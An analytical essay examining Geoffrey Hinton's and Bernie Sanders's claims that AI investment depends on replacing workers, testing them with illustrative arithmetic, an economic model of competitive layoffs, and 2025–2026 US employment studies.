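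Anne Lindsay told The Hoya that the talk scared her because the man who should be promoting AI was describing how it would take over the world. Manvi Tripathi, a government major, was struck by the comparison between AI and politicians who need power to reach their goals. Ethanson Le wasn't surprised that Sanders tied so much to inequality, but became curious about AI's effects on foreign policy.

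Others focused more on work and power. Catherine McGuire, who was about to graduate, told The Georgetown Voice that she woke up every day to another article about AI ruining her classmates' job prospects. Calla O'Neil liked that the conversation addressed the intentions of the people who control the technology. Both sat on the host institute's advisory board, and Higgins worked for the institute, so the published reactions come partly from people involved in events like this one. After the talk, Hinton turned a planned meet-and-greet with computer science students into a dinner, and Sanders joined them.

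### How Sanders used the conversation

Soon afterward, Sanders raised many of the same subjects as questions for Congress in his *Guardian* op-ed. He asked what happens to young people who form friendships with AI, citing a poll in which 72% of American teenagers said they had used it for companionship. He also asked whether leaders would be quicker to go to war if they could send robots. Hinton had made a similar argument, but Sanders didn't credit him with it. Sanders mentioned HAL again too, this time alongside Hinton's warning that AI would become smarter than humans.

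Sanders didn't cite Hinton on jobs, using his staff's report and predictions from Musk, Gates and Amodei instead. In December he gave a Senate speech that followed the op-ed closely, and the Congressional Record shows that he told senators about the Georgetown discussion. The caption to a video of the speech, Getty Images' *Senator Sanders questions impact on war, governance*, again has Hinton's name right after HAL.

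In the CNN interview on 28 December, Sanders again quoted Musk and Gates on the end of work, and mentioned his "symposium at Georgetown" only when he came to the fear of AI running the world. Given Hinton's expertise, it is reasonable to use him for that fear rather than for jobs. But Sanders's case on jobs therefore relied on two billionaires whose motives he distrusts and who have money in the technology.

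Reactions on the left were mixed. Muldowney cited the op-ed's use of Hinton in a piece whose headline accused Sanders of "platforming boosterism". The word seems odd for warnings of catastrophe, but warning that AI will soon outsmart everyone also makes the companies' products sound impressive. The activist group Progressive Democrats of America was more supportive. In *Sunday’s Town Hall* (2025), it counted at least four new AI videos from Sanders since Georgetown and urged progressives to lead on AI policy. It wanted to prevent an AI takeover "even if its odds are infinitesimal". Hinton thinks the odds are much higher. When CNN's host reminded him of his 10 to 20% estimate, he said it was a very real fear.

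In the two CNN interviews, the men's immediate demands were also far apart. Sanders called for a moratorium on data centers, a shorter workweek without a pay cut, and guaranteed healthcare. Hinton said the very least the government could do was make big companies test their chatbots properly before releasing them. When the host asked whether AI's risks outweighed its benefits, he said he didn't know.

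## The argument that AI investment depends on replacing workers

Hinton criticized the profit motive in AI months before he met Sanders at Georgetown, but at first he was talking about safety. Rogelberg interviewed him for Fortune in August 2025 about what happens once AI is smarter than people. Hinton said that company owners were after short-term profits, while researchers were curious about small problems such as getting a computer to recognize things in images. He said neither group had started by asking what would become of humanity.

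Hinton turned to jobs in September, when he told the *Financial Times* that "rich people are going to use AI to replace workers". He said this would bring "massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits", and he blamed the capitalist system, not AI. Ma (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment*, also quotes him as saying in that interview that people who tell you what is going to happen "are just being silly", although he had just made a prediction himself. He also disputed the usual account that he left Google to speak freely. He said he was 75 and ready to retire, and since he was leaving anyway, he thought he could talk about the risks.

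On 31 October, Bloomberg TV asked Hinton whether investments in data centers could pay off without destroying jobs, and he answered, "I believe that it can't." The headline of Ma (2025), *'Godfather of AI' says tech giants can't profit from their astronomical investments*, ends by making the replacement of workers a condition of any profit. That summarizes his answer fairly but overstates what he said at Georgetown eighteen days later. In Fore's account, he said there that selling AI that does people's work more cheaply was "one of the main sources of money" for repaying the investment. If there are several sources, investors could rely less on replacing workers. The Georgetown claim is easier to defend, and even on Bloomberg he had acknowledged that chatbot fees also bring in money.

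None of these quotations contains the slogan "profits over people". A similar phrase appears in a section heading in Times of Ahmedabad's *‘Godfather of AI’ on what all companies are getting wrong about AI* (2025), a blog's account of the Fortune interview, and seems to be an editor's summary. The summary is reasonable, but it suggests a deliberate choice to hurt people, while Hinton has increasingly described a race that nobody controls. At a conference in New York in May 2026, he said that competition between companies to build the smartest AI would produce beings that aren't nice to us. He said someone with stock options who wanted to reach a trillion dollars quickly would "just build a huge computer and get on with it". Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, traces the shift in Hinton's focus from bad actors to the economic system.

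In November 2026 Hinton apparently said that mass unemployment would be an unintended result of company leaders' pursuit of huge profits. This comes from a weak source, an AI-generated article on the Chinese site Sina Finance that credits the technology outlet InfoQ. But the remark fits what he told Sanders about billionaires who hadn't thought the consequences through.

### How many jobs would repay a trillion dollars

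Hinton's remarks from that autumn form a single argument, though he doesn't seem to have set it out in one place. Technology companies are investing about a trillion dollars in data centers and chips, and their investors want a profit. Wages are the largest cost that businesses buying AI can cut. The workers who lose their jobs can't find others, because AI can do those too. Without wages they buy less, so companies eventually run short of customers.

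The trillion-dollar figure is loose but reasonable. Ma cites Bloomberg figures that put capital spending by Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon at $360 billion in one fiscal year and $420 billion in the next. That makes $780 billion over two years, though Amazon spends some of its share on warehouses. OpenAI had separately announced $1 trillion in infrastructure deals with companies such as Nvidia and Oracle. Adding the two totals would probably count some data centers twice.

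As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose investors want $1 trillion back in equal parts over five years, plus a yearly return of 10% on the full amount. They would need $300 billion a year, made up of $200 billion in repayment and $100 billion in return. (If the return applied only to money still outstanding, as with a mortgage, the yearly payment would be about $264 billion.) If AI companies collected $40,000 a year for each job their software replaced, and earned nothing in any other way, they would have to replace 7.5 million jobs to bring in $300 billion a year.

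The answer depends heavily on the price and on the share of revenue that comes from subscriptions. The table shows how many million jobs AI would have to replace to bring in the rest of the $300 billion.

| Yearly price per replaced job | No subscriptions | 25% from subscriptions | 50% from subscriptions | 75% from subscriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 30.0 | 22.5 | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| $20,000 | 15.0 | 11.3 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
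| $40,000 | 7.5 | 5.6 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| $60,000 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

None of this includes electricity, staff or taxes. If running costs take half of all revenue, every number in the table doubles.

An employer saves money by replacing a worker with AI only if the worker costs more than the AI company charges. Competition between AI companies will tend to push that price down, which is worse for workers because more employers can then afford AI and the companies must replace more jobs to bring in the same revenue.

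Hinton has good reason to doubt that chatbot fees can cover the whole investment, since 1.25 billion people would have to pay $20 a month. He is also right that wages are the obvious target. Pay and benefits make up more than half of American national income, while AI that only saves electricity or paper has a much smaller market.

But Hinton leaves out a large source of revenue, employers who buy AI for the staff they keep. If companies paid $2,000 a year for each of 150 million workers worldwide, they would supply the full $300 billion without replacing anyone. The software would pay for itself if it made a worker who costs $80,000 a year 2.5% more productive. Google and Meta could also earn back part of their investment by using AI to sell more advertising. So the strong claim he made on Bloomberg, that the investment can't pay off without replacing labor, doesn't hold as a matter of arithmetic.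 His weaker claim at Georgetown seems right, because an employer will pay far more for software that eliminates a salary than for software that saves an hour a week.

Even if every dollar came from replaced workers, the investment could pay off without mass unemployment. The 7.5 million jobs in the basic case are about 4% of an American workforce of 170 million and less than a tenth of the Senate staff's 97 million. Some of those jobs could also be in other countries, since AI companies sell worldwide. A Goldman Sachs economist has estimated that AI could displace about 15 million American workers over a decade, which matches the table's figure for $20,000 a job and no subscriptions. The need to repay investors explains why companies would try to replace workers, but it doesn't show how many they will replace, and Hinton himself called the investment a bet.

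### Radiologists, health care and the demand for cheaper work

In a talk to startup founders in July 2026, Jensen Huang, then the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disputed that automating work leads to job losses. He accepted that AI would take over many tasks, but argued that a job has a purpose that remains when software does some of the tasks that serve it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks not jobs*, reports that his main example was radiology, an awkward one for Hinton.

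In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI has since spread to nearly every area of radiology, but there is still a shortage of radiologists. Hinton has conceded that he focused too much on image analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"*. Radiologists also consult other doctors, monitor patients and carry out procedures.

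The number of practicing radiologists grew by about 12% from 2010 to 2022. This often-cited figure is weaker evidence of demand than the shortage of radiologists, because half of that period came before Hinton's forecast and the number also depends on how many training places hospitals offer. The shortage means that hospitals with AI software still want more radiologists than they can find.

Huang attributed the shortage to the backlog of patients. He argued that faster scans let a hospital admit more of them, so it needs more nurses and radiologists. Hinton had made a similar argument about medicine on a podcast in June 2025. He said that if each doctor could get through five times the work, patients could receive five times the care without paying more, and that there is almost no limit to how much people want. The two men agree about health care but disagree about how much of the economy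 resembles it.

Economists put this in terms of the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Suppose AI makes workers *m* times as productive and the price of their work falls in proportion. With a constant elasticity of *e*, the number of workers needed changes by a factor of *m*^(*e* − 1). In Hinton's example, *m* is 5 and people use five times as much care, so *e* is 1 and the number of doctors stays the same. If *e* were 0.5, people would use only about 2.2 times as much care, and 45% of the doctors could provide it. If *e* were 1.5, they would use 11 times as much, and hospitals would need more than twice as many doctors. (This ignores the cost of the AI itself.)

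Call centers, Hinton's example at Georgetown, probably belong at the low end, since few people want to call their bank five times as often. Software is harder to place. Huang thinks companies have such a backlog of ideas that they will hire more engineers once AI writes the code, whereas Hinton told CNN that software projects would need very few people. But Huang had earlier told CNN that productivity gains turn into job losses "if the world runs out of ideas", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang adds voice to those warning of AI-induced job losses*.

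A supply of ideas isn't enough to protect workers, though, because someone also has to choose people over AI to carry out those ideas. The historical argument that new kinds of work replace old ones has the same weakness, since people got the new work by being better at it than machines. A radiologist still has the rest of her job when AI reads scans, but she would have no work left if AI could do all of it and any new tasks the hospital created, even if many patients were waiting. Radiology is therefore strong evidence against Hinton's timing but weaker evidence against his claim about AI as smart as a person. On Bloomberg, he said only that it wasn't clear to him that AI would create jobs as earlier technologies had.

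Other industry leaders have moved toward Huang's view. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in May 2026 that AI wouldn't cause a global "jobs apocalypse", and Amodei, who had warned of unemployment as high as 20%, now says that automation may expand what people are responsible for. These changes of tone are weak evidence, because the chief executive of an AI company benefits both when investors expect large savings on labor and when voters and legislators don't worry about job losses. Huang had an interest too, since Nvidia sold the chips, and he admitted in January 2026 that some jobs would disappear.

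### Who buys the products when workers lose their pay

The argument ends with Hinton's remark that there would be "nobody to buy their products." Two university researchers, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, have since modeled the same idea in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026). They conclude that companies would keep replacing workers even if they understood the problem perfectly.

This example takes its proportions from one of theirs and adds a $50,000 wage for illustration. Seven identical companies sell in the same market. A worker costs $50,000 a year and AI does the same job for $15,000, so each replacement saves $35,000. Displaced workers get back 30% of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half their income in this market. Each replacement therefore removes $17,500 of sales (70% of $50,000, then half of that). The seven companies share the loss equally, so the one that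 replaced the worker loses $2,500 and its competitors together lose the other $15,000.

Replacing workers also gets harder once a company has automated the easiest tasks. In this example, each further replacement costs an extra $50,000 multiplied by the share of the workforce already replaced. Before this cost, a company that counts only its own lost sales gains $32,500 from each replacement, so it replaces 65% of its workers. If all seven companies acted together, they would count the full $17,500 in lost sales and stop at 35%. In general, with a saving of *s* per job, lost sales of *l*, *N* companies and a difficulty of *k*, each company acting alone replaces (*s* − *l*/*N*)/*k* of its workers, while the best share for the companies as a group is (*s* − *l*)/*k*.

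The companies hurt themselves as well as the workers. Compared with no automation, their profit rises by about $3,100 per original job if they stop at 35% automation, but by only about $800 if they continue to 65%. With very many competitors, the gain disappears. Yet no company can do better by holding back, because it would give up its own savings and still lose sales from everyone else's layoffs.

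Hinton and Sanders disagree over whether the billionaires are short-sighted or greedy. In the model, owners who understand the problem and have an ordinary interest in profit do the same damage, so explaining it to them wouldn't help. The model fits less well with Hinton's forecast of a huge rise in profits, since companies that replace too many workers lose most of what they could have gained. The rise might come mainly at the AI companies, which collect $15,000 per job whether or not their customers end up better off.

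The model assumes that displaced workers don't recover all their lost income, so it can't be used as evidence that they won't. If they did recover it all, the gap between 35% and 65% would disappear, and if they moved to better-paid jobs, companies would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think incomplete recovery is more likely, given how much displaced workers have lost in the past. They also say that displacement would have to be faster and larger than any seen so far to cause the profit losses they predict.

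Nothing goes unsold in the basic model, either. The companies produce as much as before, and when spending falls, the price falls until customers have bought everything, so revenue shrinks. The usual objection to stories about collapsing demand also relies on falling prices. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, Albrecht complained that a scenario from the firm Citrini Research "freezes the economy at step one", with layoffs and lost income but no account of what people do when services become much cheaper. A family that pays less for accounting and software can spend more at restaurants, which then hire. *The AI Layoff Trap* has only one market, so it leaves out this shift in spending, but it argues that more markets would make things worse, because layoffs in one reduce spending in all of them. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the saving reaches customers through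 lower prices.

Another objection, in a text that CombatWombat posted on the discussion site Lemmy, comes from national accounting. Output and spending are the same total counted in two ways, so if output rises, consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too. This is true by definition whoever does the spending, so investment in data centers could rise while most households bought less. Owners' spending doesn't solve the problem in the model either. If the owners of the seven companies spent half their profits in the same market, each company would still replace 61% of its workers.

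Falling wages would slow the replacement of workers by making them cheaper to keep. In the extreme case, though, workers would keep their jobs for little more than the $15,000 that the AI costs. Official unemployment might then stay low while workers were much poorer, an outcome that Hinton's forecast of mass unemployment doesn't cover.

If 7.5 million Americans lost jobs paying $60,000 and recovered none of that income, they would lose $450 billion a year. That is about 2% of American consumer spending, enough to help cause a recession but not to leave companies without customers. Displacement would have to be closer to the Senate staff's figure of 97 million to do that. Governments could also pay people directly to keep them spending. Hinton dismissed Altman's proposal for a universal basic income because it "won't deal with human dignity", which may be true, but the payments would replace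 much of the lost spending.

### What happens to workers if the investment fails

Investors may never get their trillion dollars back. Fore cites a November 2025 estimate by the bank HSBC that OpenAI would not make a profit until at least 2030 and might need more than $207 billion to support its growth.

Huang resigned from Nvidia a year later, on 12 November 2026. Franzen (2026) asked in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang resigns* whether losing the industry's most influential dealmaker would burst a possible AI bubble. Hinton's fear is nearly the opposite, since he worries about what happens to workers if the investment in AI succeeds.

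Hinton's claim is about where AI companies' revenue comes from, so testing it would require data on their customers' payrolls as well as sales figures. An AI company that sells software to a law firm earns the same income whether the firm then dismisses a paralegal or takes on more cases. Rapid sales growth would show that the investment might pay off, but not whether the money came from replacing workers.

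Workers could suffer even if the investment fails. Josh Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, has described AI-driven spending as fragile. He thinks rising share prices have supported the economy more than data center construction has, because people who own shares spend more when they feel richer. If share prices crashed, households would cut back, and restaurants, shops and building firms would lay off people whose work no AI could do. That would be an ordinary recession, painful but likely to end as spending recovered, unlike the lasting joblessness Hinton has in mind.

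A crash wouldn't necessarily stop companies from replacing workers either. When the owner of a data center goes bankrupt, somebody else can buy the chips at a discount and sell AI for less than the first owner had to charge. This advantage would be temporary because chips go out of date within several years, and a long shortage of money would slow the development of better models. But the investment might also fail because AI companies had undercut one another's prices. At $10,000 a job, investors in the illustration need 30 million replacements to break even. If they got 15 million, they would lose a great deal of money even though twice as many people would lose their jobs as in the basic case, where the investment pays off.

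## The forecast of mass unemployment against the job data

Hinton has set no threshold or date for mass unemployment, but his argument implies a pattern that official figures should show. Unemployment would climb well above the 4 to 5% of recent years and stay there, and a growing share of the unemployed would have been out of work for more than six months. Companies would probably stop hiring beginners before they dismissed experienced staff, so young workers would have trouble first. Pay would fall behind prices as more people competed for fewer jobs. Job losses would be largest in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as customer service and software development.

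That last sign matters most, because an ordinary recession can produce all the others. By December 2026 the United States had no mass unemployment, but young people in occupations exposed to AI were finding it harder to get a job. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

### The American job market in November 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported on 4 December in *The Employment Situation* (2026) that unemployment was 4.0% in November, half a percentage point lower than in the month Hinton spoke at Georgetown.

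| | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| People unemployed | 7.78 million | 6.87 million |
| People employed | 163.76 million | 163.64 million |
| Share of adults in the labor force | 62.5% | 61.8% |
| Unemployment, degree holders aged 25 and over | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| Unemployment, teenagers | 16.3% | 13.5% |

The lower unemployment rate is less encouraging than it looks, because the number of people with jobs also fell slightly. The rate went down because the labor force, which counts only people who have a job or are looking for one, shrank by about a million. If 62.5% of adults had stayed in the labor force and all the extra people had been looking for work, the rate would have been about 5.1%, which is still far from mass unemployment. That estimate is probably too high, because many of these people may have retired. The share of adults in the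 labor force has also barely changed since January, so part of the drop may come from the bureau's yearly update of its population estimates.

Employers are hiring very little. Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, after an average gain of 67,000 a month over the previous year. Forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), which linked the weak result to high interest rates and inflation. But companies are letting fewer people go. The number of people unemployed for less than five weeks fell by 623,000 over the year, about two-thirds of the total fall in unemployment. Economists call this a "low-hire, low-fire" economy, which is comfortable for people who have jobs but makes it hard to get one. People out of work for 27 weeks or more made up 28% of the unemployed in November, which is high for a time of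 low unemployment but far below the roughly 45% reached in 2010, after the financial crisis.

Average hourly pay rose by 3.0% in the year to November. Prices rose by 3.8% in the year to October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), so the average worker's real pay probably fell slightly. Hinton has predicted that AI will make most people poorer, but inflation cuts the real pay of both roofers and programmers. An effect of AI should appear as a difference in how the two groups' pay changes.

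### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November, 71% more than in October, according to the *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas compiles the count from companies' announcements and the reasons they give. Companies blamed AI for 20,992 of the November cuts and for 142,393, or 21%, of those since January, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. The number of cuts blamed on AI from January to November was 160% higher than a year earlier.

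It still comes to only about 13,000 jobs a month. The Senate staff's total would require more than 60 times as many.

Announced job cuts of all kinds fell by 41%, from 1.17 million in the first eleven months of 2025 to 692,510 in the same months of 2026. Government accounted for more than half of that fall, with cuts dropping from nearly 300,000 to fewer than 24,000. Outside government, the total fell by a little under a quarter. But technology companies announced 16% more cuts than in 2025, and insurers more than doubled theirs.

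Companies' explanations are poor evidence of what AI is doing. A company with weak sales can impress investors by saying that it is automating. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who has argued that AI was a convenient scapegoat and wasn't good enough to do the jobs in question until December 2025. Andreessen invests in AI companies, so he has his own reasons to say this. Other employers may keep quiet about AI to avoid a backlash, and the count leaves out vacancies that nobody fills. The count also varies sharply from month to month. The number for November was 16 times the number for October, which must reflect a few large announcements rather than a sudden improvement in AI. Some of the announcements are long-range plans, such as Procter & Gamble's plan to cut its product-supply workforce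 by 20 to 30% by 2030.

Which companies cite AI for job cuts may matter more than the monthly total. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said the November cuts came from consumer-goods makers and insurers as well as technology companies, according to Inland News Today. A software company that sells AI advertises its product when it says AI replaced staff, while an insurer has less to gain from the claim. The claim will be easier to believe if many more insurers make it.

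### Fewer openings for young workers

If AI has reduced employment so far, it seems to have done so mainly through jobs that companies never fill. In a November 2026 analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak found that unemployment had risen more since late 2022 in occupations with greater exposure to AI, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations weren't losing their jobs any faster, but they were taking longer to find new ones. Borovickova and Macaluso found the same slowdown in their Richmond Fed paper, *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (2026). These findings are more relevant to Hinton's argument than layoff counts are, because he worries less about people losing a job than about their having no other job to go to.

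*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and a group called RAISE US that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. The size of that gap depends on the assumed pace, and growth would have slowed anyway if fewer people were entering the workforce. A simpler comparison is harder to dismiss: white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of this.

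The most detailed evidence comes from a Stanford University study first released in August 2025. A year later, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, extended it to June 2026. The study used anonymous payroll records from ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in the data throughout. It divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using the ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*, by Eloundou's team. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If employment in the exposed groups had grown at the same rate as in the others, it would have reached 110% of its starting level instead of 89%. The shortfall, 21 out of 110, is the study's headline figure of 19%. By the same measure, it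 was 15% in July 2025.

Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. The gap comes from hiring rather than from more dismissals of young people. The share of young people leaving their jobs has dropped since 2022, and it dropped at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used a classification of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell in the first group and was flat or rising in the second. Base pay hasn't adjusted in the same way, so the pay difference between programmers and roofers that AI might be expected to cause hasn't appeared yet.

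A gap this large can have little effect on total national employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. Even if AI caused the entire 21-point gap in growth, the lost jobs would be less than 1.2% of all jobs in the sample. Total employment in the sample grew by 6%, and even the most exposed group grew by 4% across all ages.

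ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. But government records give the finding some support. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), by Tucker at the Census Bureau, compared industries within each state and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed industries over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Here too, the main cause was a drop in hiring.

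### New graduates and Senator Warner's forecast

Two studies from September 2026 seem to contradict each other about new graduates. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13% among graduates whose majors lead to the work most exposed to AI. Fairlie and Wu, who used the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, found no jump in unemployment among recent graduates in June through August 2026 compared with earlier summers. Their unemployment rate also didn't rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees.

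Both findings can be right, because a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed in the household survey but earns less than she would have as a programmer. The Census researchers attribute part of the fall in earnings to moves into lower-paying industries. They also looked at the most exposed majors, while Fairlie and Wu's main comparison included everyone from programmers to kindergarten teachers. A forecast of mass unemployment can leave out this kind of displacement, which lowers people's earnings without putting them out of work.

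The same survey is a better test of Senator Mark Warner's forecast that unemployment among recent graduates could reach 25% by late 2028. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York put the rate at 5–6% in late 2025, so it would have to more than quadruple. The household survey includes too few recent graduates to detect a small change, but it should show the start of a rise that large. When Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who said they wanted a job but weren't looking for one, the rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. Warner's forecast could still come true, but only if the trend changes soon.

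### Interest rates, education and earlier downturns

The timing makes it hard to blame AI alone. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and had raised them by more than five percentage points by the summer of 2023. Google economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet argue in a paper, summarized in Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), that the rate increases explain much of the weakness in entry-level hiring. When rates rise, companies hire less and fewer workers quit, which leaves few openings for people without jobs.

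Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether interest rates explained the decline by adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to them. Young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed, and the adjustment barely changed that figure. They note that the gap kept growing long after rates had peaked. That is a good argument, though rates in late 2026 were still high enough for journalists to blame them for weak hiring. Tucker estimates that monetary policy may account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young workers' employment, which leaves most of it unexplained.

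Education is a bigger problem for the Stanford result. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the 18 points fell to about nine. When they also took account of interest rates and working from home, it fell to eight, with a margin of error that includes zero. Something other than AI may have reduced demand for young graduates. But AI may also be reducing demand for the written, rule-based work that new graduates do, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. The payroll data can't separate these explanations. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen say they can't yet answer definitively whether AI caused the changes.

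Economists disagree about whether the recent job data resemble those from earlier recessions. In a Dallas Fed article, *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) found that the chance of finding a job had fallen by more than three percentage points since November 2023 for young people in the group most exposed to AI. They compared this drop with past business cycles and concluded that it wasn't typical of a slump. They also noticed a flaw in the official data. The household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who wants to be a programmer but has worked only as a waiter counts as an unemployed waiter.

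Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much more young workers' employment had fallen in exposed industries than in other industries, then subtracted the same difference for workers aged 35 to 44. They found a relative fall of about 16% in the most recent period, close to their figures for the downturns of 2001 and 2008–2009, before chatbots were in use. With household survey data, the recent fall was about 12% by one method and 2% by another.

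But one difference in Meng and Chen's figures favors AI as an explanation. In the two earlier downturns, exposed industries shed older workers as well as young ones. This time their employment of older workers seems to have held steady or grown slightly. A general slump would probably hurt both groups, while software that does a beginner's work would hurt mainly beginners. The difference isn't conclusive, because a gap as unusual as the real one appeared about one time in eight when Meng and Chen randomly shuffled the exposure labels among industries in the same sector.

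Some of the doubters are on Sanders's side of politics. The Economic Policy Institute, in *Class of 2026*, concluded that exposure to AI doesn't seem to be driving graduates' weak job market, and noted that the share of young graduates in jobs that don't need a degree was higher as recently as 2017. The progressive Roosevelt Institute, in *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened*, reached a similar conclusion but insisted that the problem is real whatever its cause, because a degree protects young people from unemployment less than it used to. People who can't find a first job need help whether the cause is AI or interest rates, but a tax on robots would do little about interest rates.

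### Why studies of the whole economy find little

In 2025, researchers at the Yale Budget Lab looked more broadly at how the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation, changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They measured the change as the percentage of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the earlier mix. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, they report that the mix had changed only slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, and that some of the change had begun before ChatGPT came out.

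This is good evidence that AI hadn't eliminated whole occupations by the summer of 2025, but it is weaker evidence about the effect on beginners. If a company with 90 experienced programmers and 10 new ones stops hiring beginners, programmers as a share of all workers will barely change for a year or two, even though a beginner's chance of getting a job there has fallen to zero.

Denmark has better records of who uses AI. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) combined government data on pay and hours with two surveys, from late 2023 and 2024, of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations. It compared people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that hadn't, before and after adoption. The 2026 version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, follows workers for two years after ChatGPT's release. On average, adoption had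 no measurable effect on earnings or hours, and Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out effects larger than 2%. But work did change. Employers created new tasks such as checking AI's output, and people who adopted chatbots moved into better-paid occupations somewhat more often.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* also reports no effect in early-career jobs, so the difference between beginners and other workers can't fully explain why the Danish and American results differ. The dates probably matter more. The Danish results end in late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, while the Stanford records run to mid-2026, and the gap grew in between. The comparison group matters too. If employers across an occupation hire fewer beginners because they expect AI to improve, comparing those that already use chatbots with those that don't will show no effect, because both will have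 cut back.

If AI were replacing large numbers of workers, the effect would also show up in productivity figures, because companies would be producing the same amount with fewer hours of work. Replacing 5% of all hours without losing any output would raise output per hour by about 5.3%, which would be hard to overlook. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026). That counts against mass displacement so far. It also weakens the case that AI companies can repay their investors by making the remaining workers more productive, because those gains should show up in the same figures.

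Slow adoption would explain small effects on both jobs and productivity. Companies have to buy the software, connect it to their records, work out who is responsible for its mistakes and reorganize the work around it. Sam Altman said in the summer of 2026 that he had expected transformative AI too soon. *Think people hate AI now?* (Jackson, Ford and Irwin, 2026) notes that he attributed this to how quickly companies and society adopt AI, not to how well it works. If he is right, the effects on employment may only be delayed.

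### Hinton's forecasts about radiologists and 2026

Hinton made his best-known forecast about a profession at a conference in Toronto in 2016. He said that people "should stop training radiologists now" and predicted that deep learning would overtake them within five years, or perhaps ten. The ten-year deadline passed in the autumn of 2026, when hospitals were still short of radiologists.

American programs kept training radiologists against Hinton's advice, and in 2025 they offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since his forecast. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

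The correction is partly fair, because software has become very good at finding some kinds of abnormality in scans. But his advice to stop training radiologists depended on how many of them hospitals would need, and he was wrong about the direction of that as well. Following the advice in 2016 would have made the shortage worse. He has also underestimated the technology, since by his own account he would once have said today's chatbots were decades away. Two cases are too few to judge his forecasting by, but they are consistent with his knowing more about neural networks than about hospitals.

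When CNN asked Hinton in December 2025 what to expect in 2026, he said that AI would have "the capabilities to replace many, many jobs", beyond the call-center work it could already do. Ma (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get even better*, summarized this as AI improving enough to wipe out more human workers. That goes further than Hinton's statement, which was about what AI would be capable of.

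Hinton was right that AI would improve, and if anything he underestimated how fast. The research organization METR measures AI's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. Doubling every seven months, the rate Hinton gave CNN, would have brought it to about seven hours by November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put it at up to 27 hours for public models, on a newer and harder set of tasks.

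Hinton predicted what AI would be able to do, so the year's employment figures neither confirm nor refute his forecast. AI may be able to do many people's jobs even with unemployment at 4.0%. But a forecast of capabilities is of little use for predicting mass unemployment. In 2026, AI gained these capabilities sooner than he predicted, and unemployment fell.

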